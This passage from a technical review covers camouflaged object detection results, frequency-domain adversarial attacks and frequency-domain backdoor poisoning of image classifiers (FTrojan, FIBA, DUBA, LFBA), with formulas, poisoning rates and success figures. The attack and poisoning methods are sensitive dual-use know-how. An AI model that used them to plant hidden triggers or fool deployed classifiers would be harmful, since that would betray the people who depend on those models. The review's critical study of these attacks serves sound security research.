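| FEDER | Yes | ResNet-50 | 0.716 |
| FSEL | Yes | ResNet-50 | 0.728 |
| ZoomNet | No | ResNet-50 | 0.729 |
| FSEL with ZoomNet's input strategy | Yes | ResNet-50 | 0.743 |
| ZoomNeXt | No | ResNet-50 | 0.768 |
| FSEL | Yes | PVTv2 | 0.800 |
| ZoomNeXt | No | PVTv2-B4 | 0.838 |

ZoomNeXt leads on both backbones. Capacity doesn't explain this, because the two detectors are almost the same size: 28.5 million parameters for ZoomNeXt and 29.2 million for FSEL with ResNet-50, and 65.4 and 67.1 million with PVTv2, a family of vision transformers. Sun and colleagues don't state which PVTv2 they used, but it is probably B4, judging by the parameter count. ZoomNeXt's enlarged copy of the image preserves fine detail that a single small input loses, but it requires more computation. FSEL gained 0.015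 when it adopted ZoomNet's input strategy, and it then beat ZoomNet by 0.014. That margin is some evidence that frequency helps, although the two detectors differ in other ways too.

The published scores of the 2026 frequency-based detectors can't be compared as fairly, because their backbones differ from ZoomNeXt's. BASFNet scores 0.790 with a Swin backbone and CamoNAS scores 0.798 with a network found by its own architecture search, while ZoomNeXt's results are for ResNet-50, EfficientNet and PVTv2. Both scores are below ZoomNeXt's best, from 2023, but the different backbones could account for the whole gap. ZoomNeXt itself gained 0.070 by moving from ResNet-50 to PVTv2-B4. It gained 0.050 with PVTv2-B2, which makes the network almost exactly the same size as ResNet-50 does, so matching parameter counts would not be enough to make the comparison fair.

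Many papers compare detectors with different backbones in their main results. *SFGNet* (2025), which presents another frequency-guided detector, lists detectors with ResNet, Res2Net and vision transformer backbones together. The CamoNAS paper lists ZoomNeXt at 0.758, its score with ResNet-50 and a 352-pixel input, although ZoomNeXt's best score is 0.838. Even this lower-scoring version has a marginally better structure-measure than CamoNAS, 0.855 against 0.853.

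Errors in copying scores are as large as some of the claimed gains. FEDER's weighted F-measure on COD10K is 0.716 in Sun and colleagues' table, 0.740 in Ren and colleagues', 0.748 in *SFGNet* and 0.751 in Yu and colleagues'. The 0.740 and 0.748 match the adaptive scores that He and colleagues published for two different backbones, and the 0.751 matches an unweighted F-measure in ZoomNeXt's table. Comparing BASFNet's 0.790 with 0.751 instead of 0.716 would underestimate its lead over FEDER by 0.035.

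### Why a transform could still help

A fixed, invertible transform can make the information in an image easier to learn from, although it adds none. Suppose a rough texture produces the pixel pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a smooth one produces (1, 1) and (−1, −1). No weighted sum of the two pixels separates rough from smooth with a single threshold. For a pair (a, b), the scaled difference (a − b)/√2 is about 1.41 or −1.41 if the texture is rough and 0 if it is smooth, so its absolute value separates them. The DCT computes such differences, so the network doesn't have to learn them from a small training set.

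This would explain why raw DCT input did so little in FDNet, because the network still needs layers that turn positive and negative coefficients into a measure of texture. It also fits Gueguen and colleagues' finding that fixed DCT filters beat filters of the same size learned from a random start. *FreqAdapt* (2026) reports a similar result for detecting objects in unprocessed camera data. It applied the same kinds of image adjustment, such as white balance and brightness, to either pixels or frequency coefficients. In dark scenes, average precision was 24.9 for pixels and 27.2 for frequencies. In normal light, it was 31.9 for pixels and 35.1 for frequencies. The pixel version predicts the settings for each adjustment in a separate module, so the two versions may differ in more than their input.

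The main weakness of this argument is that most camouflaged object detectors start from a backbone pretrained on over a million ordinary photographs. The first layer of such a backbone often already has DCT-like filters, so the detector doesn't have to learn them from 4,040 images of camouflage. A frequency branch could still preserve detail that the backbone discards in deeper layers, but so could a second branch that takes pixels as input.

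### An experiment that could settle it

FDNet's DCT branch would make a good test because a pixel version can have exactly the same size. Listing the 64 pixels of each 8×8 block in three colours gives a 52×52 grid with 192 channels, the same shape as the DCT input. Every later layer can then stay the same, and only the input changes. Researchers could train the network with five inputs:

- DCT coefficients
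- the same pixels, rearranged into blocks
- a fixed random rotation of each block, which preserves its information and energy but mixes all the frequencies
- the output of 8×8 filters that start random and learn during training
- zeros, to measure the effect of the extra layers alone

Each version needs the same backbone, image size, training schedule and pixel loss, and at least five training runs to show how much the scores vary. The frequency loss needs a separate test, with and without its weighting by frequency, because an unweighted loss on DCT coefficients is just a pixel loss. NC4K would be a good main test set, since none of its images are used for training.

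If the DCT version beats the rearranged pixels and the random rotation by clearly more than the variation between runs, the improvement comes from the frequency representation. If these three score about the same but all beat the zeros, the improvement comes from giving the network a second view of the image, whatever its form. Repeating the test with 1,000 and 250 training images would also help show whether the DCT mainly saves the network from having to learn filters. If it does, its advantage should grow as the training set shrinks.

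## How do frequency-domain adversarial attacks work?

Frequency-domain attacks mostly use the same optimisation as attacks on pixels, but drop, rescale or randomise some of the image's frequencies during the optimisation. An attacker may do this to attack an unknown model in fewer attempts, to make a perturbation transfer from a surrogate model to the target, or to hide the change from people.

### The ordinary gradient attack

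Most attacks start from the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each pixel on the model's error. The iterative fast gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD, repeats the step

x′ₜ₊₁ = clip(x′ₜ + α · sign(∇J(x′ₜ, y))).

Here J is the model's error for the correct label y, and α is the step size. The sign function moves every pixel value by the same amount, in the direction that increases the error. The clip function pulls back any value that has moved more than the budget ε from the original. With a budget of 16 grey levels and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel whose gradient is always positive goes from 100 to 116.

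By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the DCT coefficients is the DCT of the pixel gradient. If the DCT is orthonormal, a plain gradient step on the coefficients (without the sign function) gives the same image as a plain step on the pixels. An attacker therefore gains nothing by switching to frequencies unless they treat some frequencies differently from others.

*Leveraging Information Consistency in Frequency and Spatial Domain for Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that calculates one gradient from the pixels and another from the DCT coefficients, then transforms the second back to pixels. The attack first changes the pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, then recalculates the gradient for the rest. With an orthonormal DCT, the two gradients are identical, so no pixels are left over. This probably explains why the method raised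 the success rate of the basic iterative attack by only 0.21 percentage points on average. It added 18.89 points to a version that modifies the pixel gradient with a kernel, which can make the two gradients differ.

### Searching only the low frequencies

A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs, so they have to find a change that misleads the model by trial and error. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and a random change to all of them usually does little to mislead the model. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) narrows the search by taking the DCT of each whole colour channel and changing only the low-frequency coefficients.

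They first used a white-box attack on ResNet-50 to check that this smaller space still contains successful perturbations. The last column below gives the perturbations' average squared errors as root mean square changes.

| Coefficients per channel | Dimensions in total | Success rate | Change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 (all) | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 28×28 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
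| 14×14 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 7×7 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

Keeping an eighth of the frequencies in each direction leaves 1/64 of the dimensions. The attack still always succeeds, but it needs a somewhat larger change.

The benefit for a black-box attacker follows from how such attacks estimate a gradient. One method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds small random patterns η₁ to ηₘ to the current image z, reads the error ℓ for each, and calculates

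gradient ≈ (1/mσ²) · Σ ℓ(z + ηᵢ) · ηᵢ,

where σ is the strength of the patterns. In a space of d dimensions, m random directions capture on average a share m/d of the gradient's energy. A hundred queries capture 0.07% of it in the full pixel space. In the space of 2,352 dimensions they capture 4.3% of whatever part of the gradient lies there. The restriction therefore pays off if the low frequencies hold more than 1/64 of the gradient's energy. A randomly chosen space of the same size would hold 1/64 on average, and the attacker would gain nothing.

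This agrees with the main finding of Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019). They controlled which frequencies a perturbation could use and found an improvement only when it kept the low ones, so shrinking the search space is not enough by itself.

In Guo and colleagues' black-box tests, the low-frequency version of NES needed a median of 12,444 queries to make ResNet-50 output a chosen wrong label, compared with 22,389 for the original. They also modified the boundary attack, which needs only the model's decision. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies, such as noise, and moves towards the original photograph in random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct answer. Their change reduced the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128.

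Part of that drop comes from making fewer queries per step. The original boundary attack makes two, while the low-frequency version uses a fixed step size for the noise and makes one. Halving the original's median to 2,010 queries would leave a reduction of about 1.8 times, the same as for NES. *Guessing Smart* (2018) also supports the use of smooth noise, as it made the boundary attack much more efficient with Perlin noise, a different smooth pattern from computer graphics.

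### Making one surrogate behave like many

An attacker who cannot query the target has to compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target. A perturbation computed on one surrogate often fails on other models because it tends to exploit that surrogate's peculiarities. Attacking several surrogates together reduces this problem, but good surrogates are hard to collect or train, so attackers usually average one surrogate's gradients over many altered copies of the image instead.

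Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, alter the copies' frequencies. They motivate this with the spectrum saliency map, which measures how strongly the error responds to each DCT coefficient:

S = ∂J(IDCT(DCT(x)), y) / ∂DCT(x).

IDCT is the inverse transform. The maps of four networks look clearly different, even though the networks presumably look at the same object in each photograph. Their spectrum simulation attack imitates this variety with the random transformation

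T(x) = IDCT(DCT(x + ξ) ⊙ M).

Here ξ is Gaussian noise, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and each entry of M is a random number between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.5, each coefficient is multiplied by a number between 0.5 and 1.5.

The row 52, 56, 64, 68 from the first section has DCT coefficients of 120, −12.62, 0 and 0.90. If we ignore the noise, multiplying these by 1, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.5 turns the row into about 48, 55, 65, 72, which has the same average but more contrast. Multiplying them by 0.8, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5 instead gives about 44, 45, 51, 52, a darker row with less contrast. At each step, the attack calculates the gradients for 20 such versions of the image and changes the image in their average direction.

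The surrogate combined with the transformation acts as a new model. By the chain rule, its saliency map is M ⊙ S, with S calculated at the altered image, so M directly scales the response to each frequency. But the multipliers in M average 1, so their effect would cancel out over many copies if S were the same for every copy. The benefit must therefore come from the surrogate responding differently to different copies. Its peculiarities then average out, while the directions that are harmful in all the copies remain.

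Long and colleagues also give a lemma stating that for any invertible matrix B₁ and any matrix B₂ of the same size, there is a matrix C such that B₁C = B₂. The lemma is true, but it doesn't show that random rescaling brings a surrogate model's map closer to the target model's.

### How well the spectrum simulation attack transfers

The test used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a perturbation budget of 16 grey levels. With Inception-v3, a CNN, as the surrogate, an attack with momentum (which carries over part of the previous steps' gradients) fooled five other undefended networks 40.6% to 50.6% of the time. Adding the spectrum transformation raised this range to 81.0–88.2%. The headline average of 88.8% over four surrogates includes attacks on the surrogates themselves, which almost always succeed, and falls to 86.7% without them.

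Long and colleagues also tested nine defended models, including adversarially trained networks and systems that clean the image before classifying it. They added the transformation to TI-DIM, an attack that already combined several techniques for improving transfer.

| Attack | Surrogate | Average success on nine defended models |
|---|---|---|
| TI-DIM | Inception-v3 | 39.0% |
| TI-DIM with pixel-based gradient averaging (VT) | Inception-v3 | 54.5% |
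| TI-DIM with images mixed in (Admix) | Inception-v3 | 66.1% |
| TI-DIM with spectrum transformation | Inception-v3 | 74.7% |
| Same, with rescaled brightness added | Inception-v3 | 79.3% |
| Same, with rescaled brightness added | Four networks together | 95.4% |

The 95.4% in the abstract therefore needs four surrogates. With one surrogate, the best combination averaged between 79.3% and 87.8%, depending on the network. The spectrum version also needs more computation than plain TI-DIM because it averages 20 gradients per step. VT also takes 20 samples and Admix uses 15 copies, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the spectrum version's lead over them.

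A control experiment applied the same random multipliers to pixels instead of DCT coefficients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the frequency version did better by 15.0 points. Long and colleagues conclude that the frequency domain captures more of the essential differences between models. A simpler possible explanation is that the frequency version varies the image strongly but leaves it recognisable. By Parseval's theorem, both versions change the image by the same energy on average, 1/12 of the total when ρ = 0.5. Multiplying pixels spreads this energy over all frequencies as coarse grain, while multiplying coefficients puts most of it where photographs have most of their energy, in overall brightness and large shapes. This explanation would also fit the finding that a DCT of the whole image worked better than one of small blocks.

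### Hiding the change in fine detail

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents SSAH, an attack that uses frequency to hide its changes to an image. SSAH penalizes visible change while making the image's features inside the network less similar to those of the original and more similar to those of the most dissimilar image in the batch. This feature attack doesn't need the network's list of classes.

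The penalty uses one level of the Haar wavelet. SSAH discards the three detail sub-bands of an image and rebuilds it from the coarse one alone, which replaces every 2×2 square with its average. If φ(x) is the rebuilt image, the attack minimises

λ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ + feature loss,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes. Suppose the attack changes the four pixels of a square by +6, −6, −6 and +6. The average stays the same, so the penalty is zero. Raising all four by 1 costs 4, though it changes each pixel much less. The perturbation therefore moves into patterns that are about as fine as the pixel grid allows.

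The penalty doesn't depend on what surrounds the square, so the ±6 pattern isn't penalized in either a clear sky or foliage. Luo and colleagues show examples in which the changes are concentrated at edges and in texture, but that must come from the feature attack or the network.

They compared SSAH with other white-box attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the altered images with the originals using the features of an Inception network. The low-frequency column shows the change in φ(x). Lower values are better for both.

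| Attack | Success rate | Largest change (grey levels) | FID | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 8 | 45.51 | 17.41 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.27% | 10 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 15 | 11.28 | 5.67 |
| SSAH without the frequency penalty | 98.56% | 3 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 3 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

SSAH gets a good low-frequency score because it minimises nearly the same quantity. FID is more informative. It falls from 11.28 for AdvDrop to 4.63 for SSAH's feature attack alone, and to 3.90 when the frequency penalty is added, so most of SSAH's FID advantage over AdvDrop does not come from the frequency penalty.

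The perturbations transfer poorly to other models. Luo and colleagues computed perturbations on surrogate networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested them on two ImageNet classifiers. They succeeded in 17% to 19% of cases, compared with 9% to 10% for random noise. This test is unusually hard because the surrogates had not been trained on the target's classes. Perturbations from an ImageNet surrogate succeeded more often against three commercial image classifiers, in 19% to 38% of cases.

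### Removing detail instead of adding it

AdvDrop (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes a network fail by discarding detail from the image's frequency components. JPEG's rounding also discards small coefficients, but an attacker can choose which ones to discard based on their effect on the network's error.

Removing detail is mathematically the same as adding a perturbation equal to the negative of that detail, so the perturbation is limited by what the image already contains. A plain wall has almost no fine detail to remove, so the attack can't add grain to it, and large changes can only occur where the picture already has texture. This helps explain how AdvDrop can have a larger maximum change than PGD in the table above but a much lower FID. Removing too much detail makes the picture blurred or blocky rather than noisy.

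*Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via Invertible Neural Networks* (2022) introduces AdvINN, an attack that both adds features from an image of another class and removes features of the original class. It uses a network whose calculation can be reversed without loss, so the information it removes from the image is kept separately.

### Training a generator to attack

All the attacks described so far solve a new optimisation problem for every image. A generator-based attack instead trains a network once, against a surrogate model, to turn any image into an adversarial one in a single pass. *FACL-Attack* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) uses frequency during that training, on the assumption that middle frequencies carry the shapes that matter in any dataset, while the lowest and highest carry colours and textures that vary between datasets.

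Their method has two parts. One randomly rescales the low and high DCT coefficients of the training images and leaves the multipliers for the middle ones at 1. The other splits the clean and the attacked image into a middle band and the rest, and passes each through the surrogate to get features z and z′. It then minimises

similarity(z_mid, z′_mid) − similarity(z_rest, z′_rest),

which pushes the middle-band features apart and holds the others together. The middle band runs from DCT index 7 to 112. For a 224-pixel image that is 3.5 to 56 cycles, a wide range that includes the 28-to-56-cycle band which people need to recognise objects.

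The generator was trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate model, and its perturbations were limited to 10 grey levels. The table gives accuracy after the attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The specialised classifiers identify bird species, car models and aircraft types.

| Training of the generator | Specialised classifiers | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.85% | 74.17% |
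| Baseline generator | 51.07% | 24.86% |
| All frequencies randomised | 47.24% | 21.68% |
| Low and high frequencies randomised | 46.24% | 20.28% |
| Middle-band feature loss only | 45.36% | 20.70% |
| Both parts (FACL-Attack) | 44.05% | 19.66% |

Yang and colleagues report that their full method beats randomising all frequencies, as in the spectrum simulation attack, by 3.19 points on the specialised classifiers. However, the full method also includes the feature loss. Comparing only the two kinds of randomisation reduces the advantage to 1.0 point, assuming that the all-frequency version had no feature loss. Even this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the bands, because the multipliers for the low and high frequencies differ from 1 by at most 1%. Most of the randomisation probably comes from the Gaussian noise that the method also adds, which affects every frequency, including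 the middle ones.

### Later refinements

Perturbations from the 2022 attack can still come to depend on particular frequencies, a weakness that two papers from 2026 address. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* (2026) gives the surrogate model several versions of the image at each step. Each version preserves the low frequencies up to a different, randomly chosen limit, so the perturbation can't rely on one fixed range. The paper reports better transfer for various iterative attacks, often with larger gains against adversarially trained models.

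Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite approach in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Samples through Frequency-Domain Attenuation*. They weaken the low frequencies during the attack because they think perturbations rely too heavily on low frequencies. This raises the success rate by about 1.53% to 8.68% over the original method.

Both methods could work if the benefit comes mainly from preventing dependence on any single band, and less from favouring the right one. Like the spectrum transformation, they are added to existing iterative attacks. The gains from attenuation are much smaller than the 35.7 points that the spectrum transformation added to TI-DIM, although the starting points differ. The newer work therefore refines how attackers vary the frequencies, with little sign of another improvement as large as the one in 2022.

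### Why low and high frequencies both work

Ordinary networks are sensitive to perturbations at most frequencies, so a white-box attacker can usually find one that succeeds in any reasonably wide band. The choice of band depends on what the attacker lacks.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Purpose of the frequency step | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency search | Answers from the target | Fewer queries | Larger, smoother changes |
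| Spectrum simulation | A surrogate | Better transfer | Many gradients per step |
| SSAH | The target's internals | Less visible changes | Weak transfer |
| AdvDrop | The target's internals | Changes limited to existing detail | Loss of detail |
| FACL-Attack | A surrogate and training data | Better transfer to other datasets | Training a generator |

Low frequencies suit an attacker who has to search without knowing the target model or whose image will be processed. Guo and colleagues' low-frequency attack kept working when the target compressed its inputs as JPEGs, which store coarse patterns most accurately, while the original attack made no progress. An attacker who knows the target and mainly wants to avoid notice is better off using high frequencies. Luo and colleagues choose them for concealment, though they acknowledge that low-frequency perturbations are especially effective against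 defended models.

The evidence on transfer is less consistent. Sharma and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. Yang and colleagues cite the same paper for the claim that low-frequency perturbations transfer less effectively between models. Both may be right if low-frequency perturbations have an advantage only against defended models. For a similar reason, the attack in *Exploring Frequencies via Feature Mixing and Meta-Learning for Improving Adversarial Transferability* (2024) uses low-frequency components to fool defended models and a different step to improve transfer to normally trained ones.

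### What a fixed budget says about visibility

Success rates are hard to interpret without the perturbation budget. The spectrum simulation attack almost always fools its own surrogate at 16 grey levels, but Jin and colleagues report a success rate of only 24.02% against Inception-v3 at a budget of 1. They give few details of that run and consider the comparison unfair to the attack, which was designed for transfer. Still, many of the high transfer rates above depend on changes that a viewer could notice. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations are perceptible at 16 grey levels.

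Yang and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible at a budget of 10, but the image quality they report corresponds to a root mean square change of about 9.5 levels, so nearly every pixel value must have changed by almost the full budget. Changing one DCT coefficient by 16, as in the first section, changes a block by only 2 levels on average, with less than a twentieth of the energy of their perturbations.

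The L2 norm isn't a reliable guide to visibility either. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the Carlini–Wagner attack has a slightly lower L2 figure than SSAH (1.51 against 1.81) but three times the FID. The L2 figures may be squared norms, since the table lists 91.78 for an attack with a budget of 8/255, which limits the norm of the perturbation to about 12 for a 224×224 image.

FID measures disturbance to a neural network's features, so it is an imperfect substitute. A perturbation that transfers well to the Inception network could raise the FID without becoming more visible, and SSAH's low score may partly reflect its poor transfer. None of these comparisons replaces asking people whether they can see the change. Professor Okuda's group designs perturbations to fit human perception, and in a Doshisha University news item he expects criteria based on perception and frequency to become more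 common, but only over the next five to ten years.

The attacks were also tested on a narrow range of models. All six undefended networks in Long and colleagues' tests are CNNs of the Inception and ResNet families, and most of the other experiments also use ImageNet classifiers. Kim and colleagues found that attacks distort different frequencies in CNNs and transformers, which suggests that a transfer rate between two CNNs may overstate how well an attack transfers to a transformer. The FACL-Attack experiments extend the evidence to other photographs by including specialised classifiers, but these still assign one label to a whole image.

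## How do frequency-domain backdoors work?

An attacker plants a frequency-domain backdoor the same way as any other, except that the trigger is a change to the image's frequency coefficients.

### Poisoning the training data

Suppose the victim plans to train on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. The attacker adds a trigger to 2,500 of them, a poisoning rate of 5%, and changes their labels to a target label such as "truck". The victim then trains a model f on the whole dataset as usual, minimising

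Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(T(x)), t).

The first sum runs over the clean images x with their labels y. The second runs over the poisoned images, where T adds the trigger and t is the target label. L measures the error. To make both sums small, the model has to classify clean images correctly and classify any image with the trigger as a truck. After training, the attacker adds the trigger to a new image, perhaps of a cat, and the model classifies it as a truck.

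In most of the attacks below, the attacker only needs to supply some of the training data. Hammoud and Ghanem, in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, assume a stronger attacker. The victim pays the attacker to train the model, and the attacker knows the architecture and has the whole dataset.

Most of the attacks in this section relabel their poisoned images, so even when the trigger is invisible, anyone who looks at a picture of a bird labelled "truck" can see the mistake. A low poisoning rate is therefore at least as important for concealment as a faint trigger. A spot check would probably find some of 2,500 wrong labels, but two could pass for ordinary errors.

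### Pixel triggers and their spectra

The earliest triggers were easy to see. BadNets stamps a small white square into a corner of the image, and Blend overlays a faint copy of another picture. Later attacks used noise with a limited norm, which people hardly notice. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) averaged the DCTs of thousands of images with and without such triggers. Every trigger it examined added strong high-frequency content that clean images lack, whether the images were small photographs, traffic signs or faces.

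The DCT is linear, so placing a small patch on an image adds the spectrum of the change to the spectrum of the original. A change confined to a few pixels contains many fine patterns, which the DCT represents as high frequencies. If an attacker brightens one pixel near the middle of a row of eight, about 57% of the change's energy falls in the upper four of the eight DCT frequencies. In an ordinary photograph, that share is usually a few per cent at most.

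Zeng and colleagues attribute Blend's high frequencies to mixing two unrelated images. This explanation is less convincing, because a weighted sum of two ordinary photographs should also have most of its energy at low frequencies. The hard outlines of their overlay, a Hello Kitty cartoon, are a more likely cause.

They used these traces to build a detector, a network trained on the DCTs of clean images and of copies with crude alterations such as random rectangles, noise, shadows and faint overlays. None of the test triggers appeared in training. The detector caught 98.50% of the images with triggers, averaged over three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a comparable detector that took pixels as input caught between 0% and 72%, depending on the trigger.

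False alarms are a bigger problem than missed triggers. Half of the test images were clean, so the published accuracies imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean traffic signs. If 5% of a traffic-sign dataset is poisoned, a detector with a 12% false alarm rate discards more than two clean images for every poisoned one. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and applied to traffic signs without fine-tuning flagged roughly 63% of the clean ones. Fine-tuning it on 100 clean traffic signs and altered copies reduced this to about 17%, but its detection rate for the Blend attack fell from 96% to 46%.

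### A smooth trigger

Zeng and colleagues then built a trigger without the high-frequency traces. They could not simply blur random patches and natural images, because backdoors with those triggers succeeded only 75.54% of the time on average and lowered the models' clean accuracy from 85.50% to 76.29%.

The better method starts from a normally trained classifier. For each image in turn, it calculates a change that would push the classifier towards a target label, blurs this change with a low-pass filter, and adds it to a single pattern shared by all images. The target is the wrong label that the pattern already tends to produce. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the trigger worked 97.25% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 84.54%.

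The victim's network learned this trigger unusually fast. The attack's success rate reached about 95% within one pass through the data, when the network still classified fewer than 30% of its training images correctly. This is probably because the pattern is already close to an adversarial perturbation that works on many images, so poisoning only has to strengthen an existing weakness.

The smooth trigger can still be detected: Zeng and colleagues' detector reached 82.49% accuracy after they fine-tuned it on images with this trigger. Hammoud and Ghanem also consider the trigger visible to people. Removing the fine patterns, which made it harder to find in the spectrum, also made it easier to see in the picture.

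### FTrojan: a fixed change to a few coefficients

In *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues present FTrojan, an attack designed above all to be invisible to people. It converts the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and changes only the colour channels because people see fine changes in colour less well than fine changes in brightness. It divides these channels into blocks, applies the DCT, and adds a fixed amount to one middle-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient. The inverse transform then gives the poisoned image.

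Adding a fixed amount to a coefficient adds the same faint wave pattern to every picture. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker can therefore compute the pattern once and add it directly to the pixels. The distinction between "frequency" and "pixel" backdoors is therefore rather small. An older attack called SIG, which most papers classify as pixel-based, also adds a sine wave, although its original version leaves the labels unchanged. FTrojan's trigger differs from SIG's mainly in that its waves are finer, much weaker and in the colour channels.

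At a 5% poisoning rate, FTrojan succeeded between 99.25% and 99.97% of the time on five datasets. In the paper's results, the default version averages a success rate of 99.67% and an accuracy loss of 0.71 points. The paper's headline figures of 98.78% and 0.56 points are averages over all the versions tested, though they appear in the text as the default version's results. Putting the same kind of trigger into the red, green and blue channels was less reliable, with a success rate of 92.05% on traffic signs.

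### FIBA: the amplitudes of another image

FIBA, which Feng and colleagues published in 2022, uses low frequencies. They designed it for medical image analysis, a field that includes outlining organs and tumours as well as classifying images. FIBA takes the Fourier transforms of the victim's image and a trigger image, and blends their amplitudes within a low-frequency region:

A′ = (1 − α) · A_image + α · A_trigger.

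The phases stay the same, so the image keeps its layout, but it takes on some of the trigger image's colours, lighting and contrast. For example, if a coefficient has an amplitude of 100 in the image and 300 in the trigger image, blending with α = 0.15 raises the image's amplitude to 130.

Unlike FTrojan, FIBA adds a different pixel pattern to each image, even when it raises a wave's amplitude by the same amount, because the wave's crests lie in different places in each image. The model therefore has to learn to recognize a change in the image's overall character instead of a fixed pattern.

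A segmentation model's labels are masks, so an attacker would replace the masks of the poisoned images. A backdoor in a camouflaged object detector could work the same way, for instance by pairing images that contain the trigger with empty masks. The success rate would need a new definition, because a mask can be partly wrong.

### Choosing frequencies from a sensitivity map

FTrojan's designers chose its frequencies by hand. Hammoud and Ghanem choose them with Yin and colleagues' Fourier heat map, which they calculate for a clean model. They then overwrite the coefficients at the most sensitive frequencies with fixed values:

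poisoned image = F⁻¹(F(x) ⊙ (1 − M) + A).

M is 1 at the chosen frequencies and 0 elsewhere, and A contains the new values. If one photograph has a coefficient of 40 at a chosen frequency and another has −10, setting both to 30 lowers the first by 10 and raises the second by 40. The change in the pixels therefore varies between images, even though the attack alters the same frequencies in each.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded only 1.54% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but 72.31% at 0.2% and 99.44% at 1%. This steep rise suggests that the network needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to learn the trigger.

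An ablation on ImageNet tests whether the map helps. With 2% of the images poisoned, the most sensitive frequencies gave a success rate of 98.01%, and two random selections gave 60.49% and 66.11%. These three triggers made changes of about the same size, so the comparison is fair. The comparison with the least sensitive frequencies is harder to interpret, because one trigger using them was much weaker than the others and reached 55.96%, while the other was much stronger and reached 92.81%.

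So a network can learn a trigger at frequencies it previously ignored if the change is strong enough. When Hammoud and Ghanem mapped that network again after training, its sensitivity had increased sharply. Using the map seems to make a faint trigger easier to learn, but the map doesn't determine which triggers are possible.

### DUBA: hiding in the pixels and the spectrum

FTrojan's few altered coefficients show up as isolated spikes in an average spectrum. Researchers designed the next attacks to avoid visible traces in either the image or its spectrum. In *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, Gao, Chen and colleagues combined three transforms in an attack called DUBA.

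DUBA first mixes wavelet details of a trigger image into the clean image. It applies three levels of the wavelet transform and alters the detail sub-bands of the second and third, which mainly describe patterns that repeat every 4 to 16 pixels. Gao and colleagues call the altered sub-bands high-frequency information, though the finest detail is in the first level, which DUBA leaves unchanged.

In the second step, DUBA combines the phases of this mixed image with the amplitudes of the clean image, so only the phases contain the trigger. A defender who compares only amplitudes finds no difference, although the pixels still differ. Large phase changes would distort the outlines of objects, so the trigger has to be weak.

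Next comes a blending step in the DCT domain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that blending two images after one DCT is the same as blending their pixels, because the transform is linear. They apply the DCT twice to achieve what they call deeper fusion, but two linear steps are still linear. If each blend gives the poisoned image P a weight of λ, their formulas reduce to

result = λ² · P + (1 − λ²) · clean image.

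With the paper's setting of λ = 0.7, the step keeps 49% of the trigger. It makes the trigger fainter, as a direct pixel blend would, and partly undoes the previous phase step, which made the amplitudes of the two images equal. Where the images' phases differ by 60°, averaging the two waves lowers the amplitude by about 13%.

Finally, DUBA randomly masks parts of the trigger, especially where the clean image is almost black or white and a change would be easy to see. Gao and colleagues also use a fainter trigger for training than for the later attack, so that the poisoned training images look more natural. The published blending formula would instead make the training trigger stronger, probably because it applies the weight to the wrong image. DUBA succeeded 99.98% of the time on CIFAR-10.

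### Searching for a low-frequency trigger

An attacker whose images will pass through compression or filtering has reason to avoid high frequencies, and two related attacks search for suitable low ones. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, present the simpler of the two, LFBA. It changes three DCT coefficients and tries different positions and strengths. For each candidate, it poisons some data, briefly trains a surrogate classifier, and calculates

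objective = backdoor error + size of the change.

Qiao and colleagues describe the search as simulated annealing. That method normally accepts some worse candidates early on to avoid getting stuck, then becomes stricter as a "temperature" falls. In their published algorithm, however, each candidate is a new random draw, and only an improvement replaces the current best. The temperature only determines how many candidates the search tries, so the method is closer to plain random search. It still found triggers that worked 99.88% of the time on CIFAR-10, which suggests good triggers are common in this range.

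"Low-frequency" is a loose label for this range, which covers about 18% of the DCT coefficients. If the region is square, it extends to patterns that repeat roughly every five pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

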